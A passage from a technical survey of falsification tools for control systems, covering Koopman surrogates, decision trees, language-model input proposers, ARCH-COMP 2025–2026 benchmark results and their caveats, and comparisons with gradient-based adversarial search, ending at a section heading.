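The x² term makes it nonlinear. If the model also tracks z = x², the rules become z(t+1) = 0.25z(t) and y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + z(t), which are both linear. This approach is named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman. Few real systems can be made exactly linear this easily, so FReaK tracks up to 20 wave-shaped functions of the state and fits the linear rule that best matches the real runs.

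FReaK then computes the reachable set, the set of all states that the linear model can reach at each moment under any allowed input. For the four-step system, x can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 after one step, and the upper limit rises to 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375 over the next three. The calculation stays manageable even with many quantities because, in a linear system, a weighted sum turns a box of possible values into another shape with flat sides.

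The last step is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear equations and some yes-or-no variables. These variables express choices in the requirement, such as which half of an "or" holds. A solver searches the reachable set for the trajectory with the lowest margin, and FReaK runs the corresponding input on the real system. If the run meets the requirement, FReaK adds it to the data and refits the model, as ARIsTEO does.

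*Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the solver is the bottleneck. The solver's work can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables, and 20 of them allow about a million combinations. Long requirements with many alternatives are therefore slow to solve even if the simulator is fast.

To limit computation, FReaK uses long time steps, usually as long as the gap between two control points. In a 100-second run with ten control points, its model has a step of 10 seconds and does not show a peak that falls between two steps. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* that a 5-second step was too coarse for an engine model, and the FReaK team had to shorten it to 1 second.

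FalCAuN, another tool in the competition, learns a finite-state machine instead of equations. On the transmission model, it allows only three throttle values and two brake values, and changes them every two seconds. It can then check the learned machine against many requirements. FalCAuN samples signals only at certain moments, which creates another kind of false counterexample. If a signal must eventually reach a threshold, it may do so between two samples, and the tool then reports a violation that did not happen. The organisers could not confirm some of its results, partly for this reason.

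### Decision trees

A decision tree divides the inputs into regions by yes-or-no tests, such as whether the first throttle value is above 62. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes FlexiFal, which can use such a tree as a surrogate for the margin. FlexiFal simulates the system on random inputs and fits the tree to the resulting margins. For each leaf, the region at the end of a path of tests, the tree predicts the average margin of the runs that fall in it.

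FlexiFal looks for leaves with a negative prediction. If it finds none, it takes the leaf with the prediction closest to zero. The conditions on the path to that leaf define a box of inputs, for example those with a first throttle value above 62 and a second brake value below 40. FlexiFal runs the real system on random inputs from the box. If too few of them violate the requirement, it adds the results to its data and fits a new tree.

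A leaf predicts the average of the actual margins of its runs, so its prediction can be negative only if at least one of those runs has already violated the requirement. Negative leaves therefore help to find more counterexamples only once the first has been found. Until then, the tool always uses the leaf closest to zero. Kundu and colleagues keep the default settings of the scikit-learn library. With these settings, a tree normally keeps splitting until each leaf holds a single run or runs with equal margins. The method then amounts to random sampling around the best run so far, within limits set by the neighbouring runs. This is much cruder than a Gaussian process, but it is very fast and can handle sudden jumps in the margin.

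The tree cannot produce false counterexamples, because every input it suggests is tested on the real system. FlexiFal's other variant does produce them, because it trains a neural network to predict the system's outputs and searches the network for violations, for instance with gradient attacks. If the real system stays within the limit on an input that the network predicted would fail, FlexiFal removes that input from the allowed set and searches again without retraining. The search can't return exactly the same input again, but it can return one right next to it, where the network is probably wrong too.

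The neural variant also needs far more preparation. For the transmission model, Kundu and colleagues spent about 21 minutes on simulations to collect ten million data points, then four hours training the network. Training that takes over ten times as long as the simulations makes sense only if the tester can reuse the network for many requirements.

### Language models as proposers

None of the methods above has built-in knowledge of cars or aircraft. A person who wanted to break a speed limit would press the throttle on the first try. LLM-Falsifier, by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, uses a language model to supply this kind of knowledge.

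The prompt asks for one new input that is likely to have a lower margin. It lists the ten most recent inputs and their margins, and the tool adds each new result until one is negative. LLM-Falsifier needs no random runs at the start, so the language model chooses even the first input. In the full version, the prompt also includes:

- the requirement, written in STL
- the names of the inputs and outputs, such as "throttle" and "speed"
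- the output values at several moments in each past run
- the moment that determined the margin, with the output values at that moment

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested how much each addition helped, using a small model, GPT-5 nano, with little reasoning. The table shows how many of ten searches succeeded and, in brackets, the average number of runs per successful search. CC5 is a requirement about the distances between five cars driving in a line.

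| Prompt contains | AT1 | AT6b | CC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and margins only | 9 (25.2) | 5 (60.2) | 10 (12.0) |
| + requirement and names | 10 (1.4) | 9 (50.7) | 5 (59.0) |
| + output values | 10 (1.4) | 10 (14.2) | 4 (49.5) |
| + critical moment | 10 (1.2) | 10 (9.3) | 7 (29.0) |

On AT1, almost all of the improvement came from the names and the requirement, which cut the average from 25.2 runs to 1.4. Breaking AT6b requires the car to go fast while its engine stays slow, and the largest gain came from the output values, which show by how much an attempt missed. On CC5, the extra information made the search worse. The CC5 requirement combines several time windows, and the small model may have misinterpreted it and kept trying the wrong strategy.

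For the main comparison, the team ran LLM-Falsifier using GPT-5 mini with a high level of reasoning. They ranked it against the tools in the 2025 competition, first by number of successful searches and then by average number of runs. LLM-Falsifier came first on 12 of 21 requirements and tied for first on two more. On six requirements, it found a counterexample on the first run in every search. Its strongest competitor was FReaK, which had been the best tool on 20 of the 21 requirements.

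Each search was capped at 100 runs to save money, while the competition allowed 1,500. The cap cannot have helped LLM-Falsifier on the 14 requirements, because all ten searches succeeded on each, but it may explain some of the failures. LLM-Falsifier never broke AT51 or AT54, the requirements on first and fourth gear. It used the same smooth curves as Ψ-TaLiRo, whose ConBO-LS broke AT54 in six of ten searches but needed about 1,000 runs on average. ConBO-LS never broke AT51 with those curves either, so that failure may be due as much to the curves as to the language model. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the failures to plateaus in the margin.

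LLM-Falsifier also failed in every search on a steam condenser and on the looser of two similar requirements for a magnet controlled by a neural network. The looser requirement is harder to violate because it allows a larger position error. LLM-Falsifier violated the stricter one in only one of ten searches, on the 97th run, while random testing violated it in every search, after about 39 runs on average. Knowing what the signals mean helps little when the fault lies in the details of a trained network.

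The full set of experiments cost around $100. On the transmission model, each step took an average of 82 seconds with GPT-5 mini, 11 with GPT-5 nano and 4.4 with a small open model. On AT6b, GPT-5 mini needed 4.7 runs on average, or over six minutes. Random testing needed about 251 runs, which would take just over four minutes at one second each. If each run took a minute, random testing would need more than four hours and GPT-5 mini about 11 minutes.

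### Does the model recognise the benchmark?

The transmission model has been a standard benchmark since about 2015, and the competition has published reports since 2017, so language models' training data may include descriptions of it. The 2025 report describes in plain English the inputs that break each requirement, because it lists ATheNA's hand-written scores. For AT1, these inputs are a high throttle and a low brake early in the run.

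Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues did not test for this. Their experiment with the prompts cannot settle the question, because the names "throttle" and "speed" would help both a model that reasons about cars and one that has memorized the benchmark. Reasoning is enough to explain the result on the AT1 requirement, since anyone who can drive would try full throttle. The researchers read the small open model's written reasoning for this requirement and found that same argument.

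Two other results count against memory as the main cause. The 2025 report gives specific throttle settings for AT51, yet the language model never broke it. GPT-5 nano broke NNx, another requirement for the magnet, on the first run of every search, even when the prompt gave no names and no requirement. FReaK needed 192 runs on average. That prompt contained nothing for the model to recognise, so a simple first guess, such as setting every value to the middle or the end of its range, probably breaks NNx.

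The model's familiarity with the benchmark could still account for part of the gain on requirements such as AT6b, where the published advice, a moderate throttle, is harder to guess. A fair test would use a plant that appeared after the model's training, or a modified transmission in which the published advice no longer works. The 2025 competition introduced five artificial systems whose signals have no physical meaning. Testing on them would also show how much the gain depends on signal names, but LLM-Falsifier's tests did not include them. Remembered knowledge is as good as any other for an engineer testing an ordinary car, but results on public benchmarks may be too optimistic for an unfamiliar machine.

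### GLLMPro

GLLMPro, a second tool built on a language model, entered the 2026 competition. Its prompt contains the requirement, a description of the system's inputs and outputs, and the margins of earlier tests. Khandait and colleagues report that it used GPT-5 with little reasoning and kept the original signal names, so the question of familiarity applies to it too.

GLLMPro has the language model propose up to eight inputs at a time, which reduces the number of calls. However, the choice of each input can't use the results of the others in its batch. Batches suit a fast simulator, but when each run is slow, it is better to propose one input at a time, as LLM-Falsifier does.

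Before GLLMPro runs an input, a filter checks that it has the right format, stays within the allowed ranges and does not repeat an earlier test. Rejected inputs do not count towards the budget of 1,500 runs. The filter compares values to 14 digits, so it rejects exact repeats but accepts inputs that differ only trivially from earlier ones.

The language model also has to name the earlier tests that each proposal builds on and give a short reason for the proposal. After the search, the tester can arrange the proposals into family trees. Many short trees mean the model kept trying new ideas, while a few long trees mean it mostly refined old ideas. These records don't influence the search, and the stated reasons may not be the model's real ones, but the records can still help a tester see where a failed search used its runs.

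## How the search methods compare on shared benchmarks

Developers usually test a falsification tool on systems they choose themselves, which makes results hard to compare between papers. ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition for tools that test or verify control systems, has a falsification category with a shared set of models and requirements.

### Rules and checks

The 2026 competition had 30 requirements. Ten concerned the car with the automatic transmission, and six concerned a line of five cars in which the tool drives the first and the others follow automatically. The rest covered an engine's fuel control, a magnet controlled by a neural network, an F-16 that must not hit the ground, a steam condenser, a pacemaker, and five artificial systems. Khandait and colleagues instructed each team to search ten times per requirement with its own tool, running the system at most 1,500 times in each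 search. Teams could enter results for free-form input signals, step-shaped ones, or both.

Earlier competitions limited searches differently. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) describes 50 searches per requirement, each with at most 300 runs. The next year, the organisers reduced this to ten searches and removed the cap on runs, to better gauge how hard each requirement was to break (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2022, *ARCH-COMP 2022 Category Report*). They also dropped a wind turbine model because every tool broke its requirements in most searches. For the transmission, the organisers chose limits that were somewhat difficult to break, so the success rates don't indicate how often real controllers have faults.

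Since 2021, the organisers have also run the submitted counterexamples on their own copy of each model. They check that the input stays within its allowed range, that the output violates the requirement, and that the reported margin agrees with the verdict. These checks uncovered configuration errors in 2021 and mismatched model versions in 2022. Some rejections are harmless. In one fuel-control test, the throttle had to stay below 61.2 degrees, and the checker rejected inputs just under that value because the file format had rounded them up to 61.2.

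Small numerical differences between two simulators can also turn a narrow violation into a narrow pass. In 2021, the organisers accepted a reported violation of AT1, the speed limit of 120, even if the speed in their own run stayed below the limit by up to 1.2. Some tolerance makes sense because full throttle without braking exceeds the limit by only 0.2. But they would also have accepted the near miss at 119.6 if a team had reported it as a violation.

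These checks do not cover the number of runs that a search needed, which the teams report themselves. Ernst and colleagues considered checking the figures in the 2021 results tables too, but the teams had not supplied enough consistent data. ARCH-COMP has a separate repeatability evaluation, which reruns tools on the same hardware, but *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) lists no falsification tool among the participants.

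### The results from July 2026

Eight tools took part in 2026. The table shows results for six of them and for the random-testing baseline on eight requirements with step-shaped inputs. Each cell gives the number of successful searches out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of runs in the successful ones. The Ψ-TaLiRo column is for its main method, ConBO-LS.

| | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
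|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (30.7) | 8 (472.6) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,131.7) |
| AT53 | 10 (1.5) | 10 (1.7) | 10 (13.1) | 10 (13) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (1.7) | 10 (4.1) |
| AT6b | 10 (472.2) | 4 (981.8) | 9 (293.6) | 10 (53.3) | 10 (252.4) | 9 (316.7) | 6 (782.2) |
| CC1 | 10 (16.4) | 10 (8.5) | 10 (32.5) | 10 (5.1) | 10 (38.8) | 10 (2.4) | 10 (18.0) |
| CC2 | 10 (12.4) | 10 (10.8) | 10 (83.5) | 10 (4.2) | 0 | 10 (1.1) | 10 (14.8) |
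| CC4 | 0 | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (43.6) | 8 (522.8) | no entry | 1 (1,387.3) |
| CC5 | 10 (37.4) | 10 (33.4) | 10 (91.9) | 10 (4.5) | 10 (52.2) | 7 (250.9) | 10 (32.2) |
| CCx | 6 (396.7) | 8 (231.4) | 3 (46.7) | 10 (39.8) | 10 (102.3) | no entry | 10 (244.2) |

AT53 requires the car to stay in third gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, and AT6b limits the car's speed if its engine speed stays low. The CC requirements concern the distances between the five cars.

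CRLFal, the reinforcement-learning tool, has the best record on these two models. In every search, it found violations of all ten transmission requirements within its limit of 100 runs. But it has no results for the fuel control, the magnet or the pacemaker.

### A speed limit that random testing never broke

On AT1, random testing failed in all ten searches, and so did ATheNA, which uses simulated annealing. CRLFal needed 30.7 runs on average, while GLLMPro, which uses a language model to generate inputs, succeeded on its first run every time.

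Random testing fails because a violation needs almost full throttle and almost no braking for 20 seconds. With five-second steps, four throttle values must all be near the maximum and four brake values near zero. Even if the most extreme fifth of each range were enough, only about one random input in 390,000 would qualify. The ten random searches together had at most 15,000 runs.

ATheNA's failure is more surprising because its hand-written score for AT1 rewards the right strategy, a high throttle and a low brake, and it also uses the margin. The annealing probably got close to the corner of the input space but never pushed all eight values far enough at once.

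Before its first run, GLLMPro had no margin data to use. It relied on the prompt and its language model's training, as did Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' tool.

A tool with no built-in knowledge of cars can also do well on AT1 if it tries extreme values early. In 2021, Breach began each search by trying up to 64 corners of the input space. With free-form signals, it broke AT1 in all 50 searches, after 11 runs on average. With step-shaped signals, only one corner in 256 combines full throttle with no braking throughout the first 20 seconds, and Breach never succeeded. FalStar, which uses the Las Vegas tree search and so also starts with extreme values, succeeded in all 50 searches with both kinds of signal, after 33 runs on average.

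### Where random testing is enough

CC1 requires that the distance between the last two cars never exceed 40. With free-form inputs, random testing broke this requirement after 10.4 runs on average, so about one input in ten violates it. ATheNA, which uses annealing, needed 59.2 runs. Annealing makes small changes to one input, so it can spend many runs in a safe region, while random testing samples the whole input space from the start.

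AT53 is easier still. About two random inputs in three violate it, and no guided search could improve much on that.

A guided search can miss a fault that random testing finds quickly. ForeSee failed in all ten searches on CC2, while random testing found a violation in every search after about 12 runs. CC2 contains only one simple condition, so ForeSee cannot have picked the wrong condition to measure. The failure must have another cause, perhaps where its optimiser starts. GLLMPro was quick on AT1 but did worse than random testing on CC5, with seven successes instead of ten and far more runs per success.

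Random testing succeeded in all ten searches on 13 of the 16 requirements for the transmission and the line of cars. On those 13, another tool can improve on random testing only by using fewer runs. The success rate shows a benefit from guidance only on the other three requirements (AT1, CC4 and CCx).

### Requirements that no entrant broke

No tool falsified SB2, one of the artificial systems, in 2025 or 2026. At every moment in the first 18 seconds, its output b must either be above 90 or fall below 50 within six seconds. An input violates this requirement if b is at 90 or less at one of those moments and then stays at 50 or more for six seconds.

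The system is an LSTM, a type of neural network with memory. Kundu and colleagues explain that its designers trained it on synthetic data made for this one requirement. The input can change only every six seconds over a 24-second run, so each input signal has four values. The artificial systems have at most two input signals, so a search has at most eight values to choose, too few for the number of dimensions to explain the difficulty. Violations may occupy a very small region, or there may be none. Few teams tried SB2, and both years' tables contain only three results for it, all zero.

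Every tool that tried the steam condenser in 2026 also failed to push its output past the safety limit, but other tools had succeeded earlier. In 2025, FReaK succeeded in all ten searches using free-form inputs, after an average of 45.1 runs. In 2021, Breach succeeded in 48 of 50 searches by encoding the input as a repeating pulse.

FReaK did not enter in 2026, so that year's results omit one of the strongest tools. In the 2025 report, Khandait and colleagues list ten successes for it on AT1 with step-shaped inputs, after an average of 4.5 runs. On AT6b it averaged 17.4 runs, while the best tool in 2026 averaged 53.3. It was not the best on CCx, where it succeeded in only seven searches and averaged 1,723.6 runs.

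### Averages that leave out the failures

The averages include only successful searches, so a tool that often fails can still have a low average. On CCx, which requires all four gaps between the cars to stay above 7.5, ATheNA averaged 46.7 runs but succeeded in only three searches, while ForeSee averaged 102.3 runs and succeeded in all ten.

A fairer comparison includes the runs that failed searches used. If ATheNA's seven failures each ran to the limit, its total was

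3 × 46.7 + 7 × 1,500 ≈ 10,640 runs

for three counterexamples, or about 3,550 runs each. ForeSee used 102.3 runs for each of its ten, so it was about 35 times as efficient.

ATheNA's figures also suggest that long searches should be restarted. Its three successes took an average of 46.7 runs and a median of 52, so all of them must have come within 90 runs. If the tester had stopped each search after 100 runs and started again, the same ten searches would have used about 840 runs, or 280 per counterexample. This estimate rests on only three successes.

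Cutting off slow searches can lower the average number of runs before success while also lowering the success rate. In 2022, with no cap on runs, random testing found violations of NNx, a requirement for the magnet, in all ten searches, after an average of 712.7 runs. In the 2026 table, random testing has eight successes and an average of 457.1 runs. The total runs across successful searches differ by about 3,470, which fits two searches that each needed more than 1,500 runs. The organisers apparently reused the 2022 results and dropped those two searches.

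Some entries do not follow the table's rules. Ψ-TaLiRo has only one success on CC4, so its average and median number of runs should be the same, but they are listed as 1,387.3 and 1,500. These numbers make sense if the team included nine failed searches of 1,500 runs each, which would mean the success came on run 373. In 2025, some averages, including FReaK's on CCx, were above the cap of 1,500.

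Ten searches are also too few to separate tools with similar results. If two equally good tools fail in two of their 20 combined searches, both failures will belong to the same tool almost half the time, so eight successes against ten is weak evidence of a difference. The averages are uncertain too. For random testing, the average over ten searches is typically off from the true value by about a third, so the difference between its 10.4 runs on CC1 with free-form inputs and 16.4 with steps could easily be due to chance.

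### What a run count includes

The organisers compare the number of simulation runs instead of time because teams use different computers. In 2021, Ernst and colleagues added that simulation usually takes up most of the search time. Its share is smaller for tools that call a language model or fit a Gaussian process between runs of a fast simulator, so a tool that needs few runs may still be slow.

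Published timings are scarce. The organisers tried to collect them in 2022, but the data were inconsistent. The reports do give a time ratio for Part-X, the other method in Ψ-TaLiRo. For AT1 with free-form inputs, it is 70.7% in both 2022 and 2026, but the 2022 report labels the ratio as the share of time spent on everything except simulation, while the 2026 report labels it as a simulation time ratio.

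Teams may also disagree about which runs to count. FalCAuN uses some runs to learn a model of the system and others to check that model. In 2021, with free-form inputs, it broke AT1 within 300 runs in 48 of 50 searches when only the checking runs counted, but in none when all runs counted.

FlexiFal's team used trial and error to find the smallest number of initial simulations that still led to a violation for each requirement. The reported counts do not seem to include these trial runs, which an engineer with a new system would also have to make.

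### Tuning, prior knowledge and reused results

Teams know nearly all the requirements beforehand and can tune their tools to them. FalStar's team limited its free-form signals to between two and four control points, already knowing this was enough to break every transmission requirement. ATheNA used hand-written scores, and GLLMPro had the original signal names. ForeSee, by contrast, used default settings for its tree search. These tools had different amounts of help, so their run counts do not measure the search algorithms alone.

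Differences in set-up can matter even more. The fuel-control requirement AFC33 limits the error in the air-fuel ratio at high throttle. In 2026, ForeSee violated it on the first run of every search, while random testing, ARIsTEO, ATheNA and Ψ-TaLiRo never did. But in 2021, ARIsTEO violated it on the first run of all 50 searches. A tool that succeeds on its first run every time does so without searching. It probably either starts from a fixed input that happens to violate the requirement or has a different set-up from the other tools.

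Many of the 2026 figures also come from an earlier year or a different input format. Ψ-TaLiRo's results are from 2025. CRLFal and FlexiFal support only step-shaped inputs, and their teams copied the results for those inputs into the table for free-form inputs. Comparing CRLFal with Ψ-TaLiRo in that table therefore partly compares steps with smooth curves. ForeSee's figures for the transmission and the line of cars are the same in both tables, but its figures for the magnet differ.

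Keeping the test problems secret until participants have submitted their tools would reduce the advantage of tuning. Holzinger and Ladner describe an experiment with such secret benchmarks in another ARCH-COMP category, for systems with simpler dynamics. The falsification category has not adopted them.

Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner in 2026, as they had in 2025, because no tool had a clear advantage over all the others. They advise engineers to choose a tool that suits their needs and note that some tools take a long time to tune for each experiment.

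## Comparison with gradient-based adversarial search

The searches described so far learn how an input affects the margin by running the system, or a model fitted to its runs, and comparing scores. People attacking a neural network can often calculate this effect from its weights. They work out how the output would respond to a small change in each input value, then adjust all the values at once.

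### Projected gradient descent

This kind of search became standard in research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that a classifier labels wrongly, usually after changes too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, find such images by projected gradient descent, which according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) is arguably the most widely used attack that relies on derivatives. It works as follows:

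1. Start from a random point close to the original image.
2. Compute the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and its derivative with respect to each colour value in the image.
3. Move every colour value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the result lies outside the allowed set, project it back, which means replacing it with the nearest allowed image.
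5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, then restart from another random point.

Steps 3 and 4 make up the formula

x_new = Π(x + α × sign(∇L(x)))

Here L is the loss, and its gradient ∇L is the list of its derivatives. The sign function turns each derivative into +1, −1 or 0, α is the step size, and Π is the projection. If each value has its own allowed range, the projection moves any value outside its range to the nearest limit.

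A falsification search wants a lower margin instead of a higher loss, so the sign in the middle changes:

u_new = Π(u − α × sign(∇m(u)))

where u is the list of numbers that encodes the input signal and m is the margin.

The two methods search sets of allowed inputs that differ greatly in size. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses a common test on photographs in which an attack may change each colour value by at most 4/255 of its range. A falsification search may set the throttle anywhere from 0 to 100. A gradient measured at one point is a better guide within a small region than across the whole input space.

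A search that only follows the local slope also works unusually well on classifiers. Mądry and colleagues ran one from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. They found many different local maxima with similar losses, so almost any starting point was good enough, though they note that a much higher, isolated maximum could still exist. In contrast, the hill climb on the four-step system stopped before reaching a violation.

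### One step on the four-step system

In the four-step system, x moves halfway towards the input at each step and must stay at or below 0.9. With a constant input of 0.5, the last output is the highest, so the margin is

0.9 − 0.0625u(0) − 0.125u(1) − 0.25u(2) − 0.5u(3)

and its derivatives with respect to the four inputs are -1/16, -1/8, -1/4 and -1/2. All four are negative, so raising any input lowers the margin. One signed step with α = 0.5 moves every input to 1 and takes the margin from 0.43125 to -0.0375, a counterexample.

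Without the sign function, each input would move in proportion to its derivative, so u(3) would move eight times as far as u(0). With α = 1, the first such step gives inputs of about (0.56, 0.63, 0.75, 1) and a margin of 0.099. The search then needs two more steps to cross the limit.

The gradient search also stops at (1, 1, 0, 0), where the hill climb stopped. The second output sets the margin there, and its derivatives with respect to the four inputs are -1/4, -1/2, 0 and 0. The first two inputs are already at their maximum, and the last two have no effect on the peak. The smooth minimum from the section on scoring solves this. With k = 10, the last two derivatives become about -0.011 and -0.0016. The sign function turns these tiny values into full steps, and two steps of 0.5 lead to (1, 1, 1, 1).

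### Getting the derivatives

A tester who can only run the system can estimate derivatives by finite differences. In the four-step system, raising u(3) from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers the margin from 0.43125 to 0.42625, so the estimated derivative is -0.5. The other three inputs need one run each, so estimating the gradient takes four extra runs. With the first run and the final check, the search takes six runs, two more than the search by hand in the first section.

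Estimating a gradient by finite differences takes more runs as the number of inputs grows. With the ten-number encoding for AT1, the speed limit on the car with the automatic transmission, each gradient takes 11 runs, so a budget of 1,500 runs allows about 136 steps. Andelfinger (2021), in *Differentiable Agent-Based Simulation for Gradient-Guided Simulation-Based Optimization*, considered finite differences for a traffic simulation with 2,500 inputs. Each gradient would have taken about 2.7 hours, so his 72-hour budget would have covered about 25 gradients.

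A noisy estimate of the derivatives takes only two runs, however many inputs there are. The first run shifts all the inputs at once, each randomly up or down, and the second reverses every shift. Suppose the four inputs start at 0.5 and shift by +0.01, −0.01, +0.01 and −0.01. The margins of the two runs are 0.434375 and 0.428125, and the estimated derivatives are +0.3125, −0.3125, +0.3125 and −0.3125. Two of the four signs are wrong. Averaging over many random patterns removes the error, but the extra runs cancel the saving.

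Automatic differentiation avoids this trade-off if the tester has the simulator's code. Its reverse form records every arithmetic operation in a run and then works backwards through them. In the four-step system, the derivative of the margin with respect to x(4) is -1. Since x(4) = 0.5x(3) + 0.5u(3), the derivatives with respect to x(3) and u(3) are both -1/2. One step further back, those for x(2) and u(2) are both -1/4. A single backward pass gives all the derivatives, however many inputs there are. Training a neural network uses the same calculation, so software for attacking classifiers can easily provide it. For physical systems, the tester needs a simulator built to compute derivatives. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) lists several from robotics, which can compute how a robot's states respond to its actions.

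### Does the margin have a gradient?

Papers on falsification often say that gradient methods cannot be used on margins. One is *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025), which looks for ways a malicious driver could make the automated cars behind crash into each other. It argues that the margin is neither smooth nor convex, so its gradient is not available and the search has to use global optimisation. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues claim only that these properties motivate derivative-free methods.

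The stronger claim is not true in general. A nonconvex function can have local minima and still have a gradient, as a neural network's loss does. The minimum and maximum in the margin's formula can prevent differentiation only at ties. Everywhere else, one condition at one moment determines the margin, and the margin's derivative is the derivative of that condition's value at that moment. For AT1, it is minus the derivative of the car's highest speed in the first 20 seconds.

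*Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) presents a tool that puts any STL margin in a form that standard deep-learning libraries can differentiate. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *STLCG++*, made the differentiation much faster by processing every time step of a run in parallel. They also smoothed the edges of the time windows, so a search can differentiate with respect to a deadline.

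Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Local Descent for Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Technical Report)*, reduce the margin without differentiating the minimum. They find the moment at which a run comes closest to the unsafe region, and the nearest unsafe point at that moment. They then change the input to bring the run closer to that point at that moment. A run's margin is its smallest distance to the unsafe region at any moment, so if the new run is closer to the region at the chosen moment than the old run was, its margin is smaller.

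The difficulty of using gradients comes mostly from the system under test, because the derivative has to pass through the whole simulation. The margin itself is rarely the obstacle. In *D4+*, the cars switch between two controllers, which is a better reason to avoid gradients than the shape of the margin.

### What breaks a gradient

An object moves at 2 metres per second until it passes the 10-metre mark, and at 1 metre per second after that. If two copies start one metre apart, the one in front reaches the mark and slows down half a second earlier, so the gap shrinks to half a metre. The derivative of the final position with respect to the starting position therefore drops from 1 to 0.5 at the switch. A calculation that treats each mode separately and ignores the shift in switching time would give 1, twice the correct value. If the object instead slowed down at a fixed time, both copies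 would slow together and the derivative would stay at 1.

Yaghoubi and Fainekos derive the correction for such jumps, but it requires the equations of every mode and the exact conditions for switching. It also applies only to small changes that keep the modes in the same order, so the derivative doesn't show when a car has to shift into a different gear to break the limit.

Some of the other obstacles also hurt searches that use only scores:

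| Obstacle | Effect on a gradient | Effect on a heuristic search |
|---|---|---|
| Mode switch | Jumps at the switch and ignores other orders of modes | The score may jump, but a large change can reach another mode |
| Discrete output, such as a gear | Zero almost everywhere | A plateau, so the score gives no direction |
| Saturation, such as an output held at a limiter | Zero while the limiter is active | A plateau for small changes, though larger ones may leave it |
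| Long, unstable run | Grows until it is useless | Similar inputs get very different scores |
| Hidden gradient | Zero, noisy or misleading | Little effect if the scores are accurate |

If a system multiplies every disturbance by 1.1 at each step, a change at the start grows about 13,800-fold after 100 steps, and the gradient is then correct only for extremely small changes. If the system multiplies disturbances by 0.9 instead, the derivative with respect to the first input shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size. This small value is accurate when the first input hardly affects the output any more, but in a smoothed simulation the smoothing can also shrink the derivative.

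A hidden gradient can arise by accident. If a controller rounds the throttle to the nearest 10 before using it, the derivative with respect to the throttle is zero almost everywhere, but a search can still compare the different scores it gets at 50 and 60. Some defences for classifiers have the same effect, which researchers call gradient masking. Djilani and colleagues mention earlier work in which training a classifier against very small input changes masked its gradients, and an attack got past the defence by doubling the size of its changes.

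Other defences in their review target the scores. One alters the classifier's reported scores to send score-based attacks in the wrong direction, and another adds random noise to each query. A heuristic search depends on accurate scores, so these defences can mislead it too. An engineer testing a controller normally computes the margin independently and does not face such defences, although sensor noise has a similar effect.

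### Adding descent to a wider search

Yaghoubi and Fainekos explored with simulated annealing and started a gradient descent whenever it found an input with a margin below 2.5. Their test system was a simulated vehicle with two off-centre thrusters, and the forces on it changed as it crossed from one region to the next. The vehicle had to steer around two unsafe areas and reach a goal within 10 seconds. The requirement was that the vehicle fail this task, so a counterexample was a successful journey. Each input consisted of 24 numbers, two for the starting position and 11 for each thruster.

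With 100 runs per search, the combination of annealing and descent succeeded in 16 of 150 searches and annealing alone in 4, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. The published percentages imply that the combination reached a margin below 2.5 in 41 searches and annealing alone in 30. Of those searches, the combination succeeded in 39% and annealing alone in 13%. Descent helped a great deal once it started, but it never started in 109 of the 150 searches. The comparison is also based on runs rather than time, and each descent run has to compute derivatives as well as the vehicle's path.

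The gain was far larger on a different kind of system. In *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) tested a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, which has internal memory. The steam flow could vary between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35.

The method is called gray-box because it needs some information from inside the model, but not its equations. At chosen moments in a run, Simulink supplies two matrices. A describes how the state's rate of change responds to a small change in the state, and B how it responds to a small change in the input. The method starts at the critical moment with λ, the difference between the state and the nearest violating state, and follows it back through time by the rule

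dλ/dt = −Aᵀλ

where ᵀ means that the matrix's rows and columns swap places. At every moment, it then changes the input in proportion to −Bᵀλ and cuts off anything outside the allowed range. This is the continuous version of the backward pass on the four-step system. If the new input lowers the margin, the next step is larger, and if not, the method tries a smaller one.

Descent alone lowered the margins from three constant inputs from 0.21, 0.24 and 0.17 to between 0.0002 and 0.0004, but never below zero, so it failed. It always succeeded when combined with a wider search. The table shows 50 searches per method, each limited to 60 seconds.

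| Method | Successful searches | Average runs | Average lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0 | 600 | 0.0843 |
| Annealing | 0 | 600 | 0.0503 |
| Random testing with descent | 50 | 87.5 | -0.0018 |
| Annealing with descent | 50 | 62.3 | -0.0016 |

Descent started after 50 consecutive random samples, or 30 annealing samples, brought no improvement. This rule transfers to other systems more easily than a fixed threshold such as 2.5, which depends on the units of the margin.

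The gradient may not fully explain the method's success. The descent could change the steam flow at any moment, while most black-box searches build the signal from a few control points. The 2021 competition showed that a search without gradients can violate a steam condenser's requirement by using a repeating pulse. A fairer test would have let the black-box methods change the input as quickly. The method also requires neural networks with smooth activation functions, and Yaghoubi and Fainekos leave the widely used ReLU, which has a corner at zero, to future work.

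### Thousands of inputs

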